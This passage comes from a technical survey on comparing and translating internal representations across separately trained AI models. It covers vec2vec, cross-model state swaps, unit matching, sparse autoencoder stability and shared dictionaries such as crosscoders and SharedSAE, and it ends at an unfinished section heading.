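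Moschella and colleagues first compared two collections of English word representations, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words. Using 300 anchors raised the average cosine similarity between a word's two representations from 0.01 to 0.86, and the nearest match to a word in the other space was usually the word itself. A word's ten nearest neighbors still differed between the two spaces, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.39.

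They then trained classifiers on relative representations and replaced the model that produced those representations, without further training. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original model underneath | Another model underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews, English to Spanish | 90 | 83 |
| Positive or negative reviews, English to Japanese | 90 | 66 |
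| Types of question, different language models | 88 | 76 |
| Photos in 20 categories, different image models | 80–92 | 53–85 |
| Photos in 1,000 categories, different image models | 73–82 | 31–62 |

For the reviews, the anchors were English texts and their machine translations. Without relative representations, the Spanish score was only 44. The method also worked with anchors from Wikipedia, so the anchors do not have to come from the task.

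The losses were largest when the classifier had to separate 1,000 categories. In the 20-category test, they were largest when the classifier had learned from the only image model whose representations had more coordinates than there were anchors. Moschella and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of anchors matters. With too few, inputs that differ in the original space can have the same relative representation. A drop from 80 to 55 would be far too large for a hospital, even though 55 is well above chance.

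### Translation without paired data

All these methods need both models to have processed some of the same inputs, or translations of them. Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec to translate between text models without shared inputs. They gave it 1 million text representations from each model, computed from different texts, and no information about which ones had similar meanings.

The translator has an input adapter for each model, a shared network in the middle and an output adapter for each model. An input adapter converts a representation into a common format, the shared network processes it, and an output adapter converts it to the target model's format. Training combines several requirements:

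- Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated representations from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. The translator does the same with the common format, so that a representation's model of origin becomes hard to detect.
- A representation that passes through the common format and back to its own space should return unchanged.
- A representation translated to the other space and back should also return unchanged.
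- Translation should preserve the dot products between representations.

A translator could fool the discriminator by producing the right overall cloud of points while assigning the wrong point to each text. The other requirements rule out most of these wrong assignments, but they cannot help if the cloud is symmetrical. In model A, for example, the four X-rays form the corners of a rectangle. Flipping the rectangle swaps image 1 with 2 and image 3 with 4 but preserves every distance, so without pairs, nothing distinguishes the flipped version from the correct one. The method can work only because real clouds are irregular in ways that are similar across models.

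Jha and colleagues tested each translation by searching for the correct match among 8,192 representations from the target model. For models built on different base networks, the correct match ranked first 82% to 100% of the time. Standard matching methods found almost no correct matches, even though they were given representations of the same texts from both models. Pairs built on the same base network were easier because their representations were nearly compatible before translation.

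The results were much worse on patient records, which differ from the questions and Wikipedia text used in training. For pairs of models with different base networks, the correct record ranked first between 1% and 60% of the time, with a median of about 12%. In one pair, the share of correct matches fell from 84% on ordinary text to 1% on the records, yet the average cosine similarity between a translation and its target barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. The records are probably so similar that a translation near the right one is also near many wrong ones. In another pair, with the same base network, translation reduced correct matches from 98% to 54%.

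Translation to and from CLIP ranged from 72% correct to complete failure. Training was also unstable, and for unrelated models only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related ones. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but a user without any pairs could not measure which was most accurate. When one of the two models supplied 10,000 representations instead of 50,000, correct matches fell from 81% to 1%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the neural translator with linear transformations.

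These failures limit the claim that text models share a universal geometry, but the successes are strong evidence that they share some geometry, because a translator trained without pairs cannot memorize which points belong together. Translation also creates a privacy risk. Anyone who obtains a database of representations may be able to translate them into a known model's space and recover information about the original texts. For some pairs of models, a language model acting as judge found some leaked information in 80% of test emails.

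### Swapping "France" for "Germany"

In November 2026, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether one language model can use another's representation in place of its own. Their paper, *Plato's Key*, covers 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Given the text "The capital of Germany is", a model normally answers "Berlin". The researchers replaced its internal state for "Germany" with another model's state for "France" and checked whether the answer changed to "Paris".

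They chose where to make the swap based on a common account of how language models recall facts. In this account, early and middle layers build up a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use that representation as a key to look up the answer stored in the weights. Using the last token also avoids having to match tokens one by one, since different models may split a name into different numbers of tokens.

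The experiment used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as the capitals of countries and the authors of books. For each pair of models, a donor and a recipient, the researchers followed these steps:

1. Keep only the facts that both models recall on their own, and divide them into training, validation and test sets so that no subject appears in more than one.
2. Run the training facts through both models and collect the states at the last token of each subject.
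3. Compute the Procrustes rotation R between the two centered sets of states. If the spaces have different widths, use the closest equivalent of a rotation between them.
4. Choose the layers for which swaps succeed most often on the validation facts.
5. On the test facts, translate the donor's state, insert it into the recipient, and count a success if the recipient gives the donor's answer.

If z is the donor's state, and μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient, the translated state is

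μ_B + s(z − μ_A)R

The number s is the spread of the recipient's states divided by the spread of the donor's, so the translated states are about as spread out as the recipient's own.

Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41% (range 34% to 46%). When the researchers inserted the recipient's own state for "France", the median was 55%. This own-state rate is the more useful comparison, since even a perfect translation is unlikely to do much better. It probably falls short of 100% because other parts of the network still contain information about Germany. In individual pairs, the translated state's success rate was 60% to 93% of the own-state rate. The controls, which included random rotations and rotations fitted to shuffled data, never exceeded 2.2%.

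Whether the two models came from the same family made little difference. The median was 43% for the nine pairs within a family and 40% for the eleven pairs across families. However, ten of the eleven cross-family pairs include Llama-3.1-8B, so the cross-family result depends heavily on that model.

Cheng and colleagues also tried other maps. The table counts the pairs in which each map did significantly better or worse than their rotation.

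| Map | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after whitening | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Trained neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Rotation with least-squares scale | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes, a rotation fitted without pairs | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Scale explains part of this pattern. Least squares pulls uncertain predictions toward the average because this reduces squared error. For a rotation, the least-squares scale equals s multiplied by the Procrustes similarity of the two sets of states. If that similarity is 0.8, the translated states are 20% closer to the center than with s, which makes "France" less distinct from other subjects. Ridge regression also shrinks predictions, and it performed about as well as the rotation once the researchers restored the scale.

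Translating with two rotations in sequence, from model A to B and then from B to C, kept a median 99% of the success rate of translating directly from A to C. To connect 12 models, researchers could therefore fit 11 rotations instead of one for each of the 66 possible pairs. With only the 256 strongest principal components of each model, the rotations kept a median 74% of their success rate. Both results suggest that the models share an arrangement with fewer dimensions than their full spaces.

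The 41% applies only to facts that both models recall, so it does not measure how much of one model's knowledge another can use. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues studied "dark memories", their term for facts that a model stores but fails to recall. A translated donor state led the recipient to the right answer for 18% of them. They conclude that recall can fail because the model forms a poor representation of the subject, even though its weights contain the fact.

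### Does a successful swap mean the same concept?

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show that one model's ability to use another's representation through stitching does not imply that the two share a concept. They used images of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit had its own background color, such as red for 0 and green for 1, so a model could classify the images by color or by shape.

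The researchers trained one model to recognize digits on randomly colored backgrounds, which forced it to use shape. They trained another to recognize colors and ignore the digits. They then stitched the color model into the shape model and trained the stitch on the main dataset. Whichever layer they used, the joined network was more accurate than the shape model alone, so the two models were compatible by the usual standard.

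The color model might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a model trained on plain colored images into a model trained on gray digits, and used only plain colored images to train and test the stitch. The joined network was right 100% of the time, compared with 99% for the digit model on its own task. The stitch still worked when they replaced the color model with random noise grouped into ten clusters. In larger experiments, they stitched together models trained on photographs and on birdsong.

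This is possible because the ten colors form ten clusters in the sender's space, and a matrix can send the centers of those clusters to any ten points we choose. The centers only need to be linearly independent, which is easy in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The stitch can therefore learn to send red to a point the receiver classifies as 0 and green to a point it classifies as 1. The connection between red and 0 comes from the labels used to train the stitch, so neither model had to contain it.

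Restricting the stitch to a rotation would not necessarily solve this. If the ten clusters are about equally far apart in both spaces, a rotation can also match them in any order. The test images in the color experiments were new, but they belonged to the same ten classes. The swap experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because its test subjects did not appear in the training facts. A map that had only memorized pairs of subjects would not work on new ones. The rotation succeeded on new subjects because the donor and the recipient arrange subjects in similar ways.

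Holding out subjects does not help when two cues always occur together. Suppose that in one hospital's data, every patient with a collapsed lung also has a chest tube. A model that detects the tube and one that detects the collapse could then look interchangeable under any of these methods. To distinguish them, researchers need images that show only one of the two cues.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* adds a related control to stitching by accounting for each model's invariances, the changes in the input that leave its representation the same. For example, changing the digit alters a shape model's representation but not a color model's. The paper argues that ordinary stitching fails because it ignores these invariances. The modified test distinguished models that rely on different cues, and it substantially reduced the stitch's use of cues that neither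 model had learned to use.

The swap experiment is also ambiguous, because a donor's state for "France" might already contain "Paris". Cheng and colleagues intend to transfer the key, "France", and have the recipient look up "Paris", but the recipient could instead be repeating the donor's answer. Success on facts that both models recall is consistent with either explanation. The dark memories have the same problem, since a donor state that contained the answer could make it seem that the recipient had stored it. Even if the translated state works as a key for France's capital, it might not work for other questions about France.

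### Weak transfer between small models

Other attempts to transfer representations between small language models have been less successful. In an informal experiment, linear maps fitted on 10,000 general text passages worked well between two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. A classifier that recognized sports news was 97% accurate after transfer, compared with 98.6% for one fitted directly to the target model. Transfer worked less well between Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a sports classifier was 71% accurate and a classifier for toxic text was 64% accurate. A classifier for positive film reviews did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

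Pythia-410M's output got worse when its internal states were replaced with translated states from Pythia-160M. The translated vectors differed in length from Pythia-410M's own by a factor of about 100, but correcting the length did not solve the problem.

The Stanford method may have done better because it chose layers by how well swaps worked and fitted the map only to states at the last token of a subject, while the informal experiment chose layers by CKA and used states from general text. Model size could also matter, since none of the 20 Stanford pairs joined two models from different families that both had under 7 billion parameters.

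## Matching single concepts between separately trained models

A swap experiment can show that one language model can use another's representation of "France", but it does not list the concepts the two models share. To make such a list, researchers have to break each representation into parts and look for each part in the other model. The earliest attempts used individual units, the parts every network already has.

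### Matching units by their activity

A *unit*, or neuron, is one coordinate of a representation. In a convolutional network, researchers usually count each filter as one unit, because it does the same computation at every image location. The order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 12 in one network may correspond to unit 80 in another.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) looked for these partners in image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and were each about 59% accurate. They ran the same photographs through two of the networks. For every unit in the first network, they found the unit in the same layer of the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, 83% of units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63%, 37% and 8% in the next three layers, then rose to 25% in the fifth.

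Some units may lack a partner because the networks divide the same information differently. If one network uses six filters to describe faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one matching leaves one filter without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the second layer, two or three units predicted a unit almost as well as all 256 did. Small groups of units thus carried the same information in both networks, even where single units did not match. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even when they used every unit, and the researchers could not explain why.

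*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to eight image models, including some that generate images, with different architectures and objectives. The method feeds generated images to the other models and keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches. Matched units typically formed around 50 concepts per dataset, including the color red, noses and outlines. The researchers also used the matches to transfer information between models. They adjusted the input of a cat generator until its units responded like their matches in a model given an image of a dog, and the generator produced a cat in the dog's pose.

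Larger models have more matched units, but these make up a smaller share of the total. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted them in language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many units has about three to five times as many matched ones. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, so the matching procedure alone does not produce the growth.

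### Why single units are poor carriers of concepts

Dravid and colleagues attribute the shrinking share to the many units that respond to several unrelated properties. Each network can combine these properties differently, whereas a unit that responds mainly to one property is likely to have a counterpart in another network.

Unit matching can fail when units mix properties, as the four X-rays from earlier show. In model A, the first unit tracks disease and the second tracks a chest tube. If we rotate the space by 90 degrees, as in model B, the units only swap places and one changes sign, so each still has a perfect match apart from that sign. If we rotate it by 45 degrees, both new units mix the two properties. Each has a correlation of 0.89 with the disease unit and 0.45 with the tube unit, ignoring signs. With a threshold of 0.5, the tube unit has no match, although the rotated model has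 lost no information about the tube.

Networks may mix properties because they need to represent more concepts than they have units. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other very little if only a few are present in any one input. In this arrangement, called *superposition*, each concept corresponds to a direction that runs across many units, so a method that examines one unit at a time will miss it.

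### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the representations of a finished model to find such directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give its standard form. An encoder turns a representation h into a long list of strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

z = σ(W(h − b₀) + b)

ĥ = Dz + b₀

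Each column of D is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1 in the model's representation space. The matching row of W determines when that entry becomes active, and b and b₀ are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In one version, called TopK, it keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes activity, for example by adding up the strengths. Versions like TopK can omit it because they limit the number of active entries directly.

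A typical dictionary for the language model GPT-2 has 16,384 entries, of which 64 are active at a time. Researchers look at the inputs that activate an entry most and try to name what those inputs have in common. Language models now often do this naming, and researchers score the description by how well it predicts which new passages will activate the entry.

The rule that limits activity in a sparse autoencoder also influences which concepts it learns. Costa and colleagues trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same images of handwritten digits. A version with a penalty on activity learned entries that looked like whole digits, while the versions that limit the number of active entries learned pen strokes. Both descriptions are reasonable, but if one researcher described model A in strokes and another described model B in whole digits, the models would appear to share few concepts.

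### Matching dictionaries after training

To compare two models, researchers can train a dictionary on each and look for matching entries. They cannot compare the entries directly, because the entries are directions in different spaces. Instead, they can run the same inputs through both models and correlate how strongly the entries activate, as Li and colleagues did with units.

Two models' sets of entries can agree as a whole even if few entries match individually. Lan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the spaces spanned by the entries of different language models are similar, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). This supports the idea that the models organize shared information in related ways, but it does not establish that a particular entry, such as one for legal citations, exists in both models.

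### Finding the concepts that only one model has

Concepts without a partner are often more interesting than the shared ones, because they may explain why two models give different answers. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a method for finding them in image models, called RSVC. It uses a simpler kind of dictionary, with only ten concepts for each category of image:

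1. Choose a category, such as blue jays, and collect the images that each model assigns to it. Cut every image into 16 patches, so that a patch is likely to show a single thing.
2. Run the patches through each model and split the resulting table of representations into two smaller tables. One contains ten concept directions, and the other contains the strength of each concept in each patch.
3. Compute the strengths again for both models on the combined set of patches.
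4. For a quick comparison, correlate the strengths of every concept in one model with those in the other and keep the highest correlation.
5. For a more accurate comparison, fit a regression that predicts the strength of a concept in one model from the full representation in the other. Then correlate predicted and actual strengths on new images.
6. For concepts with a low score, look at the patches where the prediction was much too high or much too low.

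The regression is needed because the quick comparison depends on how each dictionary divides what its model represents into concepts. One model's dictionary may have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout while the other's has two. The correlations between these concepts would be low even though both models represent ears and snouts. A regression on the second model's full representation can combine whatever information it contains.

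Kondapaneni and colleagues tested the method on two bird classifiers with a known difference. The first model was trained with a pink square on 70% of the photographs of one duck, the common eider. The second was trained with the square on half of all photographs, so the square carried no information about the species. One of the first model's concepts responded to the pink square. The second model's representations did not predict this concept's strength (the correlation was about zero), but they predicted two other concepts from the same category well, one for the duck's black and white plumage and one for water. In this case, the method identified the pink square, which is a shortcut, and showed that the first model had learned it.

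The differences between ordinary models are less clear-cut. Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6 between models, but some had a low one and still influenced the answers strongly:

- A convolutional network had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The regression from a transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that the transformer did not represent the combination.
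- A model pretrained by self-distillation had a concept for the tail of a blue jay. A model pretrained by masked reconstruction did not appear to represent the tail separately.
- A transformer had a concept for strawberries mixed with other fruit, and a convolutional network could not reproduce it.

To test whether such gaps matter, the researchers replaced a concept's real strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the model. Worse predictions changed more of the model's answers when it relied on the concept, but made no difference to its output scores when the concept was unimportant.

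The method's results depend partly on its settings. When the researchers used 20 concepts per category instead of 10, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. The label "hands lifting a barbell" is also a person's summary of a few patches, and another person might have summarized them differently.

To measure the effect of the random seed, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the self-distilled model on birds with different seeds. The copies had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 between the self-distilled and masked-reconstruction models. Different pretraining therefore reduced similarity more than a different seed did. However, both copies started from the same pretrained weights, so 0.89 probably overstates how similar two fully independent training runs would be.

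### One model, two dictionaries

All of this assumes that a dictionary reflects the model, not chance differences in how the dictionary was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested that assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training several dictionaries on one model, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights.

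Paulo and Belrose could compare the directions directly because both dictionaries describe the same space. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so 0.7 is far above chance, but two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 45 degrees apart.

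Only 42% of entries were shared between dictionaries trained on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 entries per dictionary. For the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries per dictionary, 30% were shared. Training more dictionaries increased the share of entries with a match only slowly. With nine dictionaries of the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one still had no match in the other eight.

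Many of the unmatched entries were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. If these dictionaries had come from different models, a researcher might have concluded that only one model has a concept for such citations.

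The overlap fell as the number of entries or active entries increased, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries with a penalty on activity were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found over 90% overlap for small dictionaries with this penalty. Using the same starting weights can also inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched entries between neighboring layers of Gemma 2 models, but they later learned that all of its dictionaries were trained with a single seed.

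Ghosh and colleagues found that the amount of training data also matters. They trained dictionaries on samples from one layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of entries that met Paulo and Belrose's standard.

| Training tokens | Limited number of active entries (BatchTopK) | Penalty on activity (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
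| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

All the dictionaries in each comparison were the same size. Reconstructions from dictionaries trained on less data preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those from dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the entries would recur. Having the same partner in both pairings is not enough evidence either. At 5 million tokens, 67% of entries in the first column had the same partner in both, but only 2% were close matches. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, an entry for medical topics such as cancer was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

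### Why entries fail to recur

An unmatched entry may be noise, or it may belong to one of several equally good descriptions of the same thing. Suppose part of a representation varies evenly in three dimensions. One dictionary could describe it with the entries (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another could use (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, so either can describe every point. But the cosine between an entry in one set and an entry in the other never exceeds 0.67, so none of the entries match at a threshold of 0.7.

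Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that this happens in practice. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappears in another dictionary. The average was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues used a different model and settings and required only the decoder directions to match. Most entries reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between.

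The unstable entries lay in a lower-dimensional subspace than the stable ones, and that subspace was largely the same across dictionaries. In artificial data with known concepts, the dictionaries also recovered the right subspace but not the individual concepts in it. This is consistent with what Li and colleagues found for units and what Lan and colleagues found for dictionaries of different models.

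In a related theorem, Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge to the same entries as data increases, provided that training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the entries. If several sets of entries describe a region equally well, more data cannot determine which one training will find.

Unstable entries had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did far less damage than removing stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. These results offer only limited reassurance for medicine because they are averages over ordinary text. An entry for a rare disease would also be active on few inputs, so removing it would hardly change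 the average, even if the entry mattered greatly for patients with that disease.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more reproducible dictionary by pooling the entries of several dictionaries, removing near-duplicates and keeping the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed representations about as well as an ordinary one. Some of its entries became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable entries help with reconstruction.

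Researchers have also tied dictionary entries to typical examples in the data, combined dictionaries trained with different seeds, and trained dictionaries on text that the model itself generated. Others have ordered the entries so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction and later ones add detail. Another approach avoids matching by training a single dictionary on several models at once.

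Dictionaries can be stable without being faithful to the model. Two dictionaries trained with the same seed, data and settings are identical even if their entries are unfaithful. Readable descriptions don't prove faithfulness either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries of untrained language models still received plausible descriptions.

### The baseline a matching study needs

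Suppose a study trains one dictionary on each of two chest X-ray models and finds matches for 35% of the entries. Interpreting that figure requires the match rate between two dictionaries trained on the same model. If that rate is only 40%, most of the missing matches are due to the dictionaries. If it is 90%, the models themselves seem to differ.

A matching study therefore needs at least two dictionaries for each model, trained with different seeds but the same data, size and sparsity. It should compare dictionaries from the same model by the same rule it uses between models, so a published overlap based on cosines is not a suitable baseline for matches based on correlated activity. Mahner and colleagues took a similar precaution in their survey of vision models, using repeated analyses of one model to set the ceiling for agreement between models.

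For RSVC, Kondapaneni and colleagues used a different same-model baseline, predicting each model's concepts from its own representations. Scores were much higher than between models, which shows that the regression works but not that a second extraction would find the same concepts. RSVC is still less vulnerable to differences between extractions than entry-by-entry matching, because it searches the second model's full representation and doesn't need a matching entry in that model's dictionary. But the concept it searches for comes from a single dictionary.

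With several dictionaries per model, researchers can also compare only the entries that recur. If an entry appears in every dictionary of model A and in none of model B, a plausible explanation is that the models differ, but if it appears in only one dictionary of A, its absence from B is little evidence of a difference. This filter favors properties that occur often, so it may discard the rare findings that doctors care about most. When doctors can label a finding, such as a collapsed lung, researchers can fit a probe for it on each model instead of using a dictionary.

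## Training one concept dictionary for several models

Researchers can avoid matching entries afterwards by training a single dictionary on several models at once. The models share one numbered list of entries, and each model has its own direction for every entry. If this works, a researcher who learns what entry 12 responds to in one model can use that description for all of them.

In the example of the four X-rays, model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, so disease lies along (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, while a chest tube lies along (0, 1) in A and (−1, 0) in B. A shared dictionary needs only two entries, "disease" and "tube", each with one direction per model. Image 1 has a disease strength of 2 and a tube strength of 1. Multiplying each model's directions by these strengths and adding the results gives the image's position in that model, which is (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B.

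In general, a decoder D_m for each model m rebuilds that model's representation from a list of strengths z:

ĥ_m = D_m z + b_m

Column j of D_m is model m's direction for entry j. The main designs differ in how they compute z and how strongly training pushes the models to use the same entries.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the *crosscoder* in 2024, partly to study how fine-tuning changes a model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for two models, a base language model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. One encoder reads both models' representations of the same text and produces a single list of concept strengths. Two decoders, one for each model, then rebuild the representations from that list.

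Because both models have the same strengths, any difference between them has to appear in the decoders. If an entry has a long direction in the chat model and a direction of length zero in the base model, it contributes only to the chat model. Researchers measure this with

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is 0 for an entry that only the base model uses, 1 for one that only the chat model uses, and 0.5 when the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues count entries between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared and entries above 0.9 as specific to the chat model.

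### Separate encoders for image models

A crosscoder's strengths depend on both models, so they don't show what either model would contribute alone. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) gives each model its own encoder. At every training step, the method (USAE) picks one model at random, computes strengths from that model's representations, and uses them to rebuild the representations of all the models. An entry is therefore most useful if it describes something every model represents.

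One study trained a single concept dictionary of 6,144 entries on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on category labels. The entries included colors, dog faces, bolts and groups of animal faces. More than 1,000 entries were active about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same images. When an entry was active in one model, it was active in the other two at the same image location only 27% to 34% of the time on average.

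Some entries were active almost only in DINOv2. They responded to perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. DINOv2 learns partly by matching different views of one image, so a special sensitivity to geometry is plausible.

Thasarathan and colleagues also report that more universal entries tend to be more important, with a correlation of 0.89 among entries that were often active in all three models. They measured universality here by how many times an entry was active in all the models at once, and importance by its average contribution to the reconstruction. Both measures are higher for an entry that is active more often, so part of the correlation follows from the definitions.

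Only 23% to 38% of the shared entries had a close match in a dictionary trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds can also disagree on most of their entries. Without a comparison against that baseline, the low overlap could simply reflect variation between training runs.

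### Forcing a common choice

In USAE, two encoders can still activate different entries for the same image. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) prevents this by adding up the strengths that all the models' encoders assign to each entry, keeping the k entries with the largest totals, and setting every other entry to zero in every model. The remaining entries can have different strengths in different models. Training requires each model's strengths to rebuild its own representation and those of all the other models.

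SPARC was applied to DINO, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. When entries were selected separately for each model, 48.8% of the 8,192 entries were active in exactly two of the three, and nearly half were never active for text. When the same entries were selected for every model, 84.4% were active in all three and the rest in none. On a measure of how well the concepts behind the entries agreed, SPARC scored 0.80 and USAE 0.22.

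These results show that the constraint works, but they are weak evidence about whether the models learn the same concepts. SPARC never allows one model to use an entry without the others, so no entry can be active in only some of the models. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.80 and 0.22 to this constraint.

### How SharedSAE works

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) adapted the common choice to language models and trained the dictionary to also work with one model at a time. It used four models from different families: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 entries, of which 128 are active at a time.

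The models' tokenizers split text differently, so the inputs must first be matched. An alignment program runs the same text through all four tokenizers and compares the next piece from each. If the pieces differ, it extends the shortest and compares again, until all four contain the same text. It then takes each model's representation at the last token of its piece, by which point the model has read the whole piece. In 93% of cases, a single token from each model matched immediately. The few failures involved long strings of digits or non-Latin scripts such as Khmer.

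For each piece of text, training then goes through these steps:

1. Each model's encoder computes a strength of zero or more for every entry.
2. Each model's list of strengths is divided by its length, so that all four lists have length 1. These are the model's votes.
3. The program adds the votes and keeps the 128 entries with the highest totals. Every model uses these entries, with its own original strengths.
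4. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's representation from that model's strengths.
5. Each decoder also rebuilds its model's representation from the strengths of each of the other models, after rescaling them to a suitable size.

Step 2 matters because the sizes of the models' representations differ by up to three orders of magnitude. Suppose two models vote on three entries, only one of which can be active. Model P has strengths (60, 80, 0) and model Q has (0.8, 0, 0.6). Adding the raw strengths gives (60.8, 80, 0.6), so entry 2 wins because P's strengths are so much larger. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length turns P's into (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves Q's unchanged. The total is now (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), and entry 1 wins because it is strong in both models. In an early version of SharedSAE with raw votes, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total vote. With normalized votes, each model accounted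 for about 25%.

The training loss combines the errors from steps 4 and 5:

loss = average self-reconstruction error + λ × average cross-reconstruction error

Each error is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt representations, divided by the squared length of the real one. The researchers set λ to 1 and added a small term that keeps entries from becoming permanently unused. Self-reconstruction makes the entries describe each model's representations, and cross-reconstruction ties an entry's strength in one model to what the other models represent.

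In half of the training steps, the program replaces the vote in step 3 with the choice of one randomly selected model. Without these single-model steps, the encoders would train only with entries that all four models had chosen together, but a later user may run only one of them. In the early version, when Gemma chose alone, leaving out these steps reduced the fraction of variance that the dictionary explained in Gemma from 0.727 to 0.155.

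### Results on four language models

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with a separate dictionary for each model and with earlier shared designs that they trained on the same text. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. To test whether the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses to predict the next token, they also replaced the real representation with it and measured the model's predictions. In the last column, 1 means the model predicts as well as it did with the real representation, and 0 means it predicts no better than with an average representation.

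| Dictionary | Explained variance, all models choose together | Explained variance, one model chooses alone | Prediction quality, one model chooses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each model | – | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | – | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.770 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6% of the variance that separate dictionaries explain, so sharing a dictionary loses little by this measure. A crosscoder trained on the four models had an explained variance of only 0.574. SPARC's low score comes mostly from Gemma, where explained variance was 0.251 when the active concepts were selected using Gemma's activations alone. For the other three models it was between 0.73 and 0.75.

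The comparison puts the earlier methods, USAE and SPARC, at some disadvantage. Neither was developed for language models, so Ognev and colleagues had to adapt both, and they had to write their own version of USAE because they found no published code. However, they helped SPARC, which rebuilds only the direction of a representation, by supplying the correct length for every token. With one fixed length per model, SPARC would have scored 0.490 instead of 0.613.

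Concept strengths computed from one model can be used to rebuild another model's representation. When the second model's decoder used entries and strengths selected from the first model alone, the second model kept 94% of its prediction quality on average, compared with 95% to 97% when it used its own strengths.

### Letting each model choose alone

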